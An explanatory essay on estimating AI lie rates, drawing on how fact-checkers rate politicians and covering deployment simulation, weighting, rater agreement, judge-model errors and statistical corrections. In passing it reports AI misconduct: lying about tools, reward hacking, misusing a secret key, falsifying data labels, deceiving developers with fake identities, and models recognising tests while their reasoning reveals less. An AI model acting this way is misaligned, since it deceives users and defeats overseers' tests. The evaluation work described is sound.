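The researchers finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the real results. They forecast that the model would lie about tools in 198.2 of every 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 206.8. This would have been hard to guess, because the previous model's rate was only 65. But they also forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they expect to reduce.

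Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes on which the challenging prompts did no better than chance. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall, because many rates hardly changed. The simulation is useful mainly when a model's behaviour changes a lot, and those are the cases a developer most needs to know about.

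Outsiders can also use the method with public data, though their forecasts will be less accurate. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them. When the researchers replayed 100,000 of these instead of recent ChatGPT conversations, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for the recent conversations. An error of that size is small enough to distinguish a rate of one in 100 from one in 10,000, but too large to rank two similar models with much confidence.

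OpenAI has since applied the method to agents, which are harder to simulate because they run programs and change files. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released that September, reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had both models complete the final step of each. Another model simulated the outside tools so that neither model being tested could do real damage. The system card reports 34 flags at severity 3 or above for Astra (0.063%) and 73 for Sol (0.135%).

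The gap is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that Astra lies half as often. The flags cover misbehaviour of all kinds, and the examples in the system card are mostly about permissions, such as using a secret key to read messages without asking. OpenAI usually classes overclaiming success and overstating confidence as less severe. Flags at severity 1 or 2 fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, and the decrease included deception and concealed uncertainty. This is better evidence about honesty, but it still doesn't measure how often the models lie. OpenAI also based the labels on the models' written reasoning, and it found that Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from misbehaviour that the judge could no longer detect.

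Neither model received a flag at severity 4, the highest level. If a random sample contains no cases, the true rate is, with 95% confidence, below roughly three divided by the sample size. For 54,218 tasks, that is about 1 in 18,000, assuming the judge would have caught every case. An agent that handles a million tasks a day could misbehave this badly about 50 times a day without contradicting the result. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which uses much larger samples of ChatGPT conversations, puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages and recommends adversarial tests for anything rarer.

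### Combining hard prompts with ordinary ones

A tester doesn't have to choose between ordinary conversations and hard prompts. Survey researchers often divide a population into groups, or strata, and sample some groups more heavily than their size would justify. They then weight each group's result by its true share of the population. For a lie rate, the calculation is

overall lie rate = *W*₁*p*₁ + *W*₂*p*₂ + *W*₃*p*₃ + …

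where *W* is a stratum's share of real use and *p* is the lie rate within it. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for failures too rare for their simulation to catch.

Suppose a developer sorts a chatbot's conversations by how much reason they give the model to lie. The figures here are invented.

| Stratum | Share of real use | Lie rate | Contribution to overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
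| Ordinary requests | 98% | 0.1% | 0.098% |
| Mild pressure, such as a user who wants good news | 1.9% | 5% | 0.095% |
| Strong pressure, such as an instruction to hide a fault | 0.1% | 40% | 0.040% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **0.23%** |

If the tester draws the same number of prompts from each stratum and averages the results without weighting them, the lie rate is 15%. With the weights, it is 0.23%. The unweighted rate is about 65 times the weighted one, though both come from the same answers.

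Ordinary requests have a very low lie rate, but they are so common that they produce about 42% of all lies. A developer that tested only prompts with strong pressure would be studying the stratum that produces the smallest share, 17%. That might still be the right priority if those lies do the most harm.

The tester divides the prompts between strata according to the purpose of the test. The next table shows the expected results for 3,000 prompts. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the overall rate.

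| Ordinary / mild / strong prompts | Lies found | Standard error of the overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,940 / 57 / 3 (as in a random sample) | 7 | 0.09 percentage points |
| 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 451 | 0.10 percentage points |
| 2,610 / 349 / 41 | 36 | 0.065 percentage points |

Testing equal numbers of prompts from each stratum produces by far the most lies to study, but it estimates the overall rate slightly less precisely than a random sample does. Ordinary requests make up 98% of real use, and the tester now has only 1,000 of them, with about one lie among them. The division in the bottom row minimises the standard error and is as precise as a random sample of about 5,500 prompts. It samples each stratum in proportion to its share of real use multiplied by how much the answers within it vary. A tester doesn't know that variation in advance but can estimate it from a small trial.

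The method's weakness is that its result depends on the weights. If strong pressure made up 1% of real use instead of 0.1%, and ordinary requests correspondingly less, the overall rate would be 0.59%, two and a half times as high. Usually only the developer can measure these shares, and someone still has to decide where mild pressure ends and strong pressure begins.

Weighting can't make MASK's published figures represent real conversations, because nobody has measured what share of those conversations resembles each of its prompts, and it includes no ordinary conversations. A tester can give more weight to a stratum with few cases, but not to one with none. PolitiFact's percentages have the same problem, because it deliberately leaves out claims that nobody would doubt. Salvador Rizzo checked every factual claim at one Trump rally, so his results needed no weights, but they described only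 that rally.

### When a model recognises a test

Even a well-chosen sample of prompts can mislead if the model can tell that it is being tested, because it may behave differently in tests than in other conversations. The problem is milder with politicians, who know that fact-checkers may examine anything they say in public.

Ren and colleagues tried to make their prompts realistic. They avoided prompts written by language models because these tend to contain names like "ABC Company" and "John Doe", which suggest that nobody will really be deceived. But models have become much better at noticing tests since then. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations and 5.1% of those from simulated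 deployment.

It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Its mistakes on real conversations were reasonable too, since many involved users testing the model's abilities or seeking help with schoolwork.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. The researchers therefore searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, was being tested. Such statements appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, 1.2% of tests for cheating on tasks and 26.8% of tests for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals of its own. Models therefore seem to notice testing most often in tests meant to catch them deceiving people.

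The problem has grown with newer models. In the simulation with Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model showed awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This result is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI could leave out only the cases in which a model wrote that it might be in a test. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, pointed out that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so its true rate of test awareness could be higher.

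OpenAI puts more trust in a different check. It showed Sol pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and Sol mistook the simulated record for the real one 42.6% of the time. Perfectly realistic simulations would give 50%. Sol therefore had trouble telling the two apart, though Astra may be better at distinguishing them.

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, ran a test that simulated research on the welfare of AI models. Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra in only 17 of 10,000. But in 41% of samples across Apollo's tests, and 51% at its highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in these tests weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. This is sensible, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects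 a test could produce the same results as a model that always behaves well.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra very difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. In some runs, Astra went beyond the exercise to attack software projects on the simulated internet, and it created fake identities to deceive their developers. It often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. If it was willing to deceive only people it correctly believed to be imaginary, the exercises overstate how often it would deceive real ones. The institute doesn't yet know how much the possibility of a simulation influenced Astra, and it warns that a model could also mistake a real situation for a simulation.

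Suppose a model lies on 3% of a tester's prompts and recognises half of them as tests. If it never lies when it recognises a test, all the lies fall in the other half, where its lie rate is 6%. If it lies only when it thinks that nobody real will be deceived, its lie rate on the unrecognised half is zero. The 3% is consistent with both, so a tester should report the rates for recognised and unrecognised prompts separately.

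Separate rates help less when a model suspects a test but doesn't mention it in its output. The tester can then write two versions of each prompt that differ only in how much they look like a test. One might concern "ABC Company" and end with an exam-style question, while the other puts the same request in the middle of a real user's conversation. If the model lies equally often in both versions, recognizing the test probably has little effect on the result. If the rates differ, the realistic version gives a better estimate of how often the model will lie to users.

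## Rating the answers and allowing for rater error

Once a tester has collected a model's answers, somebody has to decide which are lies. Fact-checkers make a similar decision when they rate a claim. Two organisations sometimes rate the same claim, so researchers can measure how often they agree. Their results appear to conflict. Lim reported "little agreement" between PolitiFact and the Post, but Markowitz and colleagues found that the same two organisations almost always agreed on whether a claim was false. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, compared PolitiFact with Snopes and found only one real conflict among 749 claims.

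### Where fact-checkers agree

Lim's working paper reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, which Lim considered much too low for social science. Lim also wrote in an early draft that 14 of 70 statements had received "two completely opposite ratings", and some news outlets ran headlines saying that fact-checkers couldn't agree on what was true. Poynter checked the draft's tables and found no such opposites. Lim had converted both organisations' scales to five steps, and neither organisation gave the most accurate rating to a statement that the other placed in the two least accurate steps.

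The "opposites" appeared because Lim had then split each scale into an accurate and an inaccurate side. PolitiFact's Half True and the Post's two Pinocchios counted as accurate, and anything worse counted as inaccurate. PolitiFact rated four claims Mostly False that the Post gave two Pinocchios, so these neighbouring ratings counted as opposites. Kessler told Poynter that the line between two and three Pinocchios was fuzzy, and the Post's Trump database puts two Pinocchios on the inaccurate side.

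In the later version of the study, both organisations rated 77 of the same statements. Their ratings matched on 49, were one step apart on 22, and were further apart on the other six. These counts come second-hand from *Study Confirms Fact-Checkers Are In Fact Bad at Their Jobs*, a post on the website of the commentator Dan Bongino, and are considerably more favourable to fact-checkers than the post's title suggests.

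Markowitz and colleagues also found that most differences were small. For 109 statements, the correlation between the Post's ratings and PolitiFact's was 0.45, where 1 would mean the two rose and fell together perfectly. In one of the larger gaps, the Post gave four Pinocchios to Trump's claim to have won awards on environmental protection, but PolitiFact rated it Half True because he had once received an award for donating land in New York State.

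Their evidence for agreement on true or false is weaker than it sounds. The Post's database contains no true statements, so the two organisations could hardly disagree about a statement in it that PolitiFact rated Half True or worse. The 64 statements that PolitiFact rated True or Mostly True are a better test. Only one of them appeared in the database, though others may be missing because the Post never checked them. The four researchers also checked ten statements themselves without consulting any fact-checker. All four agreed on eight, and one researcher was unsure about each of the other two.

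Lee and colleagues had more material, because Snopes and PolitiFact both check true claims as well as false ones. The researchers used a program to match claims across more than 22,000 articles from 2016 to 2022. Of the 749 matches, 521 (69.6%) had the same rating. They then read the other 228 and sorted them by the reason for the difference.

| Reason | Claims | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snopes has extra categories | 98 | Snopes can label a claim "Scam" or "Satire" |
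| Different focus | 59 | Both found that Congress hadn't raised its own pay by 21%, but PolitiFact chose Mostly False because office budgets had gone up |
| Different key fact | 57 | Snopes checked whether five people died in the Capitol riot, and PolitiFact whether only one did |
| Different timing | 13 | Snopes called a rumour about the rapper DMX's vaccination unproven, and PolitiFact called it false three days later |
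| Real conflict | 1 | They disagreed about whether Ben Carson's phrase "anyone caught involved in voter fraud" referred only to immigrants |

"One conflict in 749" is a generous summary. The researchers looked for innocent explanations of the disagreements but didn't check the agreements in the same way, and some of those must be accidental. According to their *Matching claims appendix* (2023), about a quarter of the pairs the program matched in a trial on Lim's data weren't the same claim. Most fact-checks rate the claim false, so unrelated claims will often get the same rating. The 59 differences of focus also matter to a reader, who sees "False" on one site and "Mostly False" on the other.

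So the three studies mostly differ in what they count as a disagreement. Fact-checkers who rate the same claim often differ by one step in rating how wrong it is, and sometimes they disagree about what the claim is, but they rarely reach opposite verdicts.

However, two organisations had each thought these claims worth an article, so the claims probably include more clear cases than a rater would normally meet. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's software had picked because they looked doubtful, concerned politics or health, or had spread widely. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article and labelled it true, misleading, false or "can't tell". All three chose the same label for only 49% of the articles, and for 9% they chose three different ones. They agreed less about political articles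 than about others. An AI tester also has to rate every answer, including the muddled ones.

### Agreement beyond chance

A raw percentage of agreement can look impressive when one label is much more common than the other. Two raters who each call almost everything honest will agree most of the time even if they never read the answers. Cohen's kappa subtracts this kind of agreement:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

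Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label.

Suppose that two raters label 100 answers as follows.

| | Rater B: lie | Rater B: not a lie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Rater A: lie** | 2 | 5 |
| **Rater A: not a lie** | 5 | 88 |

They agree on 90 answers, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. Each rater calls 7% of the answers lies and 93% not lies. If they chose at random at those rates, they would agree on about 87% of the answers (0.07² + 0.93²). Kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23.

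That low figure fairly describes how well the raters identify lies. Of the 12 answers that at least one of them called a lie, they agreed on only two. If they had agreed on 45 lies and 45 honest answers and disagreed on the other ten, with each rater calling five of those lies, their raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80.

Ordinary kappa treats ratings one step apart as a complete disagreement, which makes it a harsh measure for a scale like PolitiFact's, though a weighted version gives partial credit for near misses. Kappa also tends to fall when lies are rare, even if the raters are just as good. Suppose two raters each catch 80% of lies and wrongly flag 1% of other answers, and their mistakes are unrelated. Their kappa is about 0.65 if half the answers are lies, but about 0.35 if only 1% are. A tester who moves from pressure prompts to ordinary conversations should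 therefore expect a lower kappa and shouldn't conclude that the raters have become careless.

For these reasons it is better to publish all four numbers in the table than any summary of them. Readers can calculate kappa from the four numbers, but kappa alone isn't enough to reconstruct them.

### Does agreement show accuracy?

Uscinski and Butler thought that fact-checkers treated facts as unambiguous when they were often open to interpretation, and so saw lies where there was a real political debate. Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied with a study showing that fact-checkers were highly consistent with one another. A table in the American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* shows that, on 150 claims from advertisements in the 2008 and 2012 campaigns, the Post, PolitiFact and FactCheck.org agreed between 95%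 and 100% of the time, depending on the year and on which of them had checked the claim. Amazeen's research on those campaigns treated all degrees of inaccuracy alike, because the organisations' scales didn't match.

Uscinski answered that agreement among fact-checkers doesn't mean they are accurate. They could agree because they all have access to the truth or, just as easily, because they share the same political biases.

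Uscinski is right about the logic. When two raters disagree over a yes-or-no label, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half the rate at which they disagree. Agreement sets no such limit, because both raters can be wrong. It is better evidence of accuracy when the raters don't tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each rater is wrong about 10% of claims. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82% of the claims and are right about 99% of those. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every claim but are right about only 90%.

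Fact-checkers aren't fully independent of one another. When PolitiFact rated the DMX rumour false, its article cited the check that Snopes had published three days earlier. Fact-checkers also read many of the same sources and tend to have similar training.

But "just as easily" seems too strong. If shared bias produced most of the agreement, we would expect fact-checkers to agree about contested political questions as readily as about plain facts. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of Lim's results, however, they agreed less often on ambiguous statements than on obvious truths and falsehoods. The same article describes a 2015 study in which fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt. We would expect roughly this pattern from people who look at the same evidence and find some of it unclear, though it doesn't rule out a bias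 that affects only the unclear cases.

### What a crowd can add

One way to test for shared bias is to bring in raters with different politics. Allen and colleagues recruited 1,128 Americans online and showed each the headline and opening sentence of 20 of the Facebook articles. They averaged the ratings of small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and compared these averages with those of the three professionals, who had researched the articles in full.

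When participants could see who had published the article, the ratings of a group of eight correlated at 0.58 with the professionals' average. The professionals' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. With a group of 22, the correlation with the professionals' average rose to 0.66.

This comparison makes the crowd look slightly better than it is, because the average of three professionals is steadier than any one professional's rating and therefore easier to match. If a fourth professional agreed with each of the three as well as they agreed with one another, the fourth's ratings would correlate at about 0.72 with their average. A crowd of 22 is therefore useful but probably not quite a substitute for one more expert.

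The balanced groups agreed with the fact-checkers about equally well on political and other articles, which is some evidence against Uscinski's suspicion. But individual participants who preferred the Democratic Party agreed with the fact-checkers more, as did those who knew more about politics. The party difference alone doesn't show whether the fact-checkers lean left or the Democrats in this sample were better at spotting false headlines.

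Averaging helps because one person's error tends to cancel another's. It can't remove a mistake that most of the group makes or settle a question that is unclear to everyone. Where the three professionals had been unanimous, a crowd of 26 people had at least a 90% chance of rating a random true article above a random untrue one, whether or not they saw the publisher's name. Where the professionals had disagreed, the chance was between 74% and 78%.

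Lay readers may rate AI answers more accurately than news, because many of the labels in MASK require careful reading but no research. For example, a reader may only have to decide whether a reply puts the US poverty rate above or below 5%. But having eight people read each of 45,000 answers would require 360,000 judgements, so it makes more sense to have people label a sample and use it to check the judge model.

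### Judge models that make the same mistakes

Uscinski's objection applies even more strongly to a vote among several judge models than to a crowd, because developers train language models on much of the same text and in similar ways.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong answers, so if two models both answered wrongly at random, they would choose the same wrong answer a third of the time. When two of the models studied were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time on average. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

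The researchers then used some of the models as judges, with each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges gave inflated scores to models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer correct whenever they would have made the same mistake. If a tester asks a judge model whether a statement is false without giving it a reference answer, the judge can likewise accept a popular misconception as true.

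Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much a vote is worth. They took five small models, gave each of them two styles of prompt to make ten judges, and asked every judge which of two responses was better. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. The formula for repeated runs of one prompt applies to judges as well, and it gives

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

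so the ten votes contained about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Ignoring this can change the result of a test. In up to 28% of the researchers' comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if they treated every vote as a separate piece of evidence.

Stronger judges made fewer mistakes but were more likely to make them on the same answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. If their errors had been unrelated, a majority vote of the three would have been right about 98% of the time. It was actually right 93.3% of the time, so the second and third judges added very little. Adding five weaker models to six strong ones doubled the amount of independent information, but a majority vote of all eleven was right slightly less often than the three-judge vote.

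Nobody has shown that training data causes the shared errors, though it is an obvious possibility. Judges from different companies shared errors about as often as Google's Gemini models did with one another. Adjusting for how hard each comparison was for the weaker models made little difference on the main dataset, and one common kind of further training didn't make the small models' errors more alike.

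These experiments concerned which response was better, and judges might share fewer errors when they label lies. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)* suggests that the problem isn't confined to one task or one type of judge. In that study, two kinds of automated judges scored work against a list of criteria and agreed with each other more than with human labels. Shared training may explain this. The human raters may also have followed unwritten conventions, in which case some of the judges' "errors" came from gaps in the instructions.

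Misconceptions shared by judges are less of a risk for MASK than for a test in which judges decide whether each reply is a lie, because MASK's judge model only has to identify the position each reply takes. Judges could still misread replies in the same way, for example by treating a falsehood as an evasion because it begins with a polite hedge. Three judges that made this mistake would agree on the labels, and all three would report too few lies.

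### What MASK's agreement figure leaves open

Researchers can check an automated judge for errors by comparing its labels with human ones. Ren and colleagues took 150 examples covering all the models and types of pressure, did every step of the judge's labelling by hand, and calculated from their own labels which examples were lies. Their results matched the automated ones in 86.4% of cases.

With a sample of 150, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 81% to 92%. The researchers tested 30 models, so the sample contained only about five examples from each, too few to show whether the judge made more errors with one model's style than with another's.

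A bigger problem is that the 86.4% agreement figure doesn't distinguish between false alarms, where the judge flags an answer that isn't a lie, and missed lies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured lie rate was 26.6%. If the human labels are correct and the judge was wrong about 13.6% of Claude's answers, as it was about the sample as a whole, Claude's true lie rate could be anywhere from 13.0%, if every mistake was a false alarm, to 40.2%, if every mistake was a missed lie. The measured rate would be correct only if the mistakes were evenly divided, because they would then cancel out.

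The real error is probably well within those limits, since a judge is unlikely to make only one kind of mistake. Some disagreements may also have been between "honest" and "evasive", which don't affect the lie count. But we can't correct the lie rate without knowing how many mistakes of each kind the judge made.

### Correcting the rate

Two numbers describe the division. Sensitivity is the share of real lies that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves unflagged. The flags then come from two sources:

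observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, we can solve this for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978, which medical researchers use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for judge models, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from answers that people have also labelled.

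The correction matters most when lies are rare. Suppose an AI agent carries out 54,000 tasks, about as many as in OpenAI's comparison of Astra and Sol, and lies in 0.1% of them. The judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, which most testers would consider good.

| | Lies | Other tasks | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 43 | 54 | 97 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 53,892 | 53,903 |
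| **Total** | **54** | **53,946** | **54,000** |

The judge flags about 97 tasks, and more than half of the flags are false alarms. The observed rate is 0.18%, nearly twice the true rate. The formula recovers the true rate: (0.0018 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.1%.

This judge labels 99.88% of the tasks correctly. It would score lower on raw agreement than a judge that never flagged anything, which would be useless but right for 99.90% of the tasks.

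The direction of the error also depends on how common lies are. With these figures, the judge overcounts lies when the true rate is below about 0.5%, because its false alarms outnumber the lies it misses, and undercounts them when the rate is higher. It could therefore exaggerate how often a model lies in ordinary use and understate how often it lies on pressure prompts, which would make the gap between the two look smaller than it is.

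### How far to trust the correction

The formula's accuracy depends on the two numbers that go into it, and when lies are rare, a small error in the specificity changes the estimate greatly. With the same 97 flags, a tester who thought the specificity was 99.95% instead of 99.9% would estimate a true rate of 0.16%. A tester who thought it was 99.8% would get a negative estimate, because a judge with that specificity should have produced more than 97 false alarms even if the agent had never lied.

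*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this to reviews of scientific papers, using a classifier to decide whether points from different reviewers are similar. On hand-labelled pairs, the classifier correctly recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate fell below 3.2%, the expected rate of false alarms. This sensibly avoids negative rates, but the 3.2% comes from three mistakes, and one more would have raised the threshold to 4.3%.

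A tester looking for lies in one task per thousand needs far more labels than this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty that accounts for both the test and the labelled set. If the tester in the example had estimated specificity from 1,000 honest answers, that alone would give the corrected rate a standard error of about 0.12 percentage points. This is larger than the 0.1% rate the tester is trying to measure, and more than five times the error from having only 54,000 tasks. When lies are rare, most of the labelling budget for the correction should therefore go to honest answers.

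It is often less work to have people read every flagged answer, and here there are only 97. If the readers are reliable, they will remove the 54 false alarms and leave 43 confirmed lies. The tester then only has to allow for the lies the judge missed, and dividing 43 by the judge's sensitivity of 80% gives an estimated total of about 54 lies. The sensitivity is still difficult to estimate, because a random sample of unflagged answers will contain hardly any lies. Testers can mix in known lies and see how many the judge catches, but lies written for the purpose may be easier to spot than a model's own.

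The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the new answers as on the labelled ones. It still works if lies are more common in one set than in the other, which is an advantage over some rival methods, but it can be wrong if lies are harder to recognise in one set. For example, a judge that people have checked on MASK's short replies may miss many more lies in the long record of an agent's work.

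A judge's error rates can also differ between the models it marks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested judge models on two other models' answers to biology questions. It measured each judge by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. One judge scored 0.38 on the answers of Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on those of Gemma 3 12B. In these tests, a correction that used the same error rates for both models could produce a confident conclusion that the less accurate model was better. A tester should therefore check the judge separately on each model, and be suspicious of the corrected rates if the judge is poor on any of them.

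All of this treats the human labels as the truth. Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume that people either agree or have a way to settle disagreements, but the three professionals in Allen and colleagues' study all gave the same label to only about half the articles. If two people independently label each answer in the checking set, the tester can at least report how often they disagreed. When they can't agree on whether an answer is a lie, it makes little sense to count the judge's label as an error.

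### When the judge finds no lies

OpenAI's comparison of Astra and Sol produced no flags at the highest severity, which set an upper limit on the rate of such flags but didn't show that it was zero. The same reasoning applies to lies. If a model lies at a rate *r*, the chance of seeing no lies in *n* independent answers is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so 3 ÷ *n* is the upper limit at 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For example, if there are no lies in 150 answers, the rate is below about 2% at that confidence level.

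If the judge catches only some of the lies, the limit becomes

3 ÷ (*n* × sensitivity)

A sensitivity of 80% raises the limit for 54,000 tasks only slightly, from 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 14,400. But sensitivity could be much lower for a kind of lie that nobody anticipated when writing the judge's instructions. If the judge caught only 10% of such lies, the limit would be 1 in 1,800, and the tester could not confidently rule out that the agent had told 30 of them in 54,000 tasks.

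A judge that flags nothing may also be faulty. With a specificity of 99.9%, it should raise about 54 false alarms in 54,000 honest tasks, and the chance of it raising none is negligible. If it flags nothing, either its specificity is much better than the tester believed or it has stopped working as intended, perhaps because it can't read the format of the new answers. Before reporting zero lies, the tester should put some known lies among the answers, in the same format, and see whether the judge flags them.

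## Comparing lie rates between AI systems

People mostly want a lie rate so they can compare it with another, and they were comparing politicians this way long before anyone tested an AI model for honesty. PolitiFact publishes a running tally of its ratings for each politician. In 2009 its editor, Bill Adair, likened the tally to the career statistics on a baseball card and called it a "batting average". Unlike a batting average, which covers every official at bat, the tally covers only the claims that PolitiFact's reporters chose to check.

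### Does one party say more that is false?

In Smart Politics (2011), the political scientist Eric Ostermeier tallied 13 months of PolitiFact's ratings by party. PolitiFact had checked 191 statements by Republicans and 179 by Democrats, all current or former officeholders. It rated 39% of the Republican statements False or Pants on Fire, compared with 12% of the Democratic ones.

Later counts had similar results. According to the Center for Media and Public Affairs' *Study* (2012), PolitiFact rated Republicans' statements false twice as often as Democrats' during the 2012 campaign. LegBranch's *Are Members of Congress "Truthful?"* (2013) gives the centre's next figures as 32% for Republicans and 11% for Democrats. These counts all add up the choices of one organisation, PolitiFact, so they don't confirm one another as independent studies would.

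People also disagreed about what the ratio meant. In 2009, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, another political scientist, John Sides, had found a similar ratio of almost three to one in a few dozen ratings of claims about healthcare reform. He concluded that the reform's opponents had been more dishonest, whereas Ostermeier suspected PolitiFact of targeting Republicans. Adair answered such counts by writing, "We are journalists, not social scientists." Glenn Kessler told Poynter (2013) that the Post's results might also favour one party in a given period, simply because he chose claims by newsworthiness and reader interest.

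If both parties' claims were equally often false and selection alone produced Ostermeier's gap, reporters' preference for false claims over other claims would have to be about 4.5 times as strong for Republicans as for Democrats, however common false claims were. This figure comes from comparing two ratios. PolitiFact rated 74 Republican statements False or worse and 117 better, a ratio of 0.63. For Democrats the numbers were 22 and 157, a ratio of 0.14.

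Democrats held the presidency and, for nearly all of the period, both houses of Congress. Reporters may have checked Democrats' claims because they mattered and Republicans' claims because they sounded wrong. Still, such a lopsided preference seems more likely to explain part of the gap than all of it.

Selection can also hide a real difference. If reporters check half of each party's false claims and 5% of its true ones, a party whose claims are false 20% of the time gets a published record that is 71% false. A party whose claims are false 10% of the time gets a record that is 53% false. The first party makes false claims twice as often, but its record looks only about a third worse.

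A few famous politicians don't account for the gap between the parties. Sarah Palin had eight ratings in the bottom three categories and Michele Bachmann had seven, more than any other Republican politician. Leaving out all 21 of their statements lowers the Republican share in those categories only from 53% to 51%, compared with 25% for Democrats.

The ratings of commentators and campaign groups fit less well with a general bias against conservatives. PolitiFact rated 29% of conservatives' statements and 31% of liberals' statements False or worse. But the sample included only 56 statements by conservatives and 29 by liberals. When Ostermeier also counted the next category up, the shares were 50% for conservatives and 41% for liberals.

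One reader who commented on Ostermeier's post suggested that parties in power speak more carefully because they face more scrutiny. A similar count in 2003, when Republicans governed, might then have shown worse ratings for Democrats. If so, the gap is real but has more to do with being in opposition than with either party. Another reader, commenting on MinnPost (2011), objected that Ostermeier could show bias only by selecting his own claims from both parties and comparing their accuracy. Without such a sample, the ratings could reflect either bias or a real difference in accuracy.

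Markowitz and colleagues also looked for political bias by repeating part of their Trump study for Joe Biden's first hundred days. PolitiFact had rated 11 of Biden's statements Half True or worse, and six of these (55%) also appeared among the 78 on the Post's list, compared with 77% for Trump's term. With only 11 statements, the underlying overlap could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%, so it may be the same for both presidents. The Post had either missed the other five statements or decided that they didn't meet its criteria, so their absence doesn't mean that it rated them true.

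This suggests that fact-checkers choose different statements to check whichever party is in office. It can't show that they treat the parties evenly, because two organisations' selections would still overlap if both overlooked the same Democratic falsehoods. The Post's totals for each president's first hundred days are better evidence on that question, since the same team used the same procedure for both.

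### The same prompts for every model

AI testers can avoid most of this argument by giving every model the same prompts, but the choice of prompts can still favour one model over another. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, names seven models that contributors were trying to catch out when they wrote the prompts. Four of the seven appear in the 2025 results, and their lie rates may be too high for this reason.

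The effect looks small. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the seven, lied on 43.5% of the prompts, and its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, which wasn't, lied on 44.9%. GPT-4o mini, also one of the seven, lied on 45.3%, and GPT-4o, which wasn't, lied on 44.5%. But closely related models may lie on the same prompts, so these comparisons could miss a penalty that a whole family shares.

Anthropic describes a clearer case in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. One test checks whether a model invents the output of a tool it doesn't have. Anthropic built the test from prompts that Claude Opus 4.6 had failed, and it warns that this lowers Opus 4.6's score. Building a test this way makes newer models look better by comparison.

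Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic used a better method to study destructive actions in coding work. It collected starting points from the failures of several Claude versions, tested the models on each set and averaged the results, so that the choice of starting points didn't put only one model at a disadvantage.

### One table, two rankings

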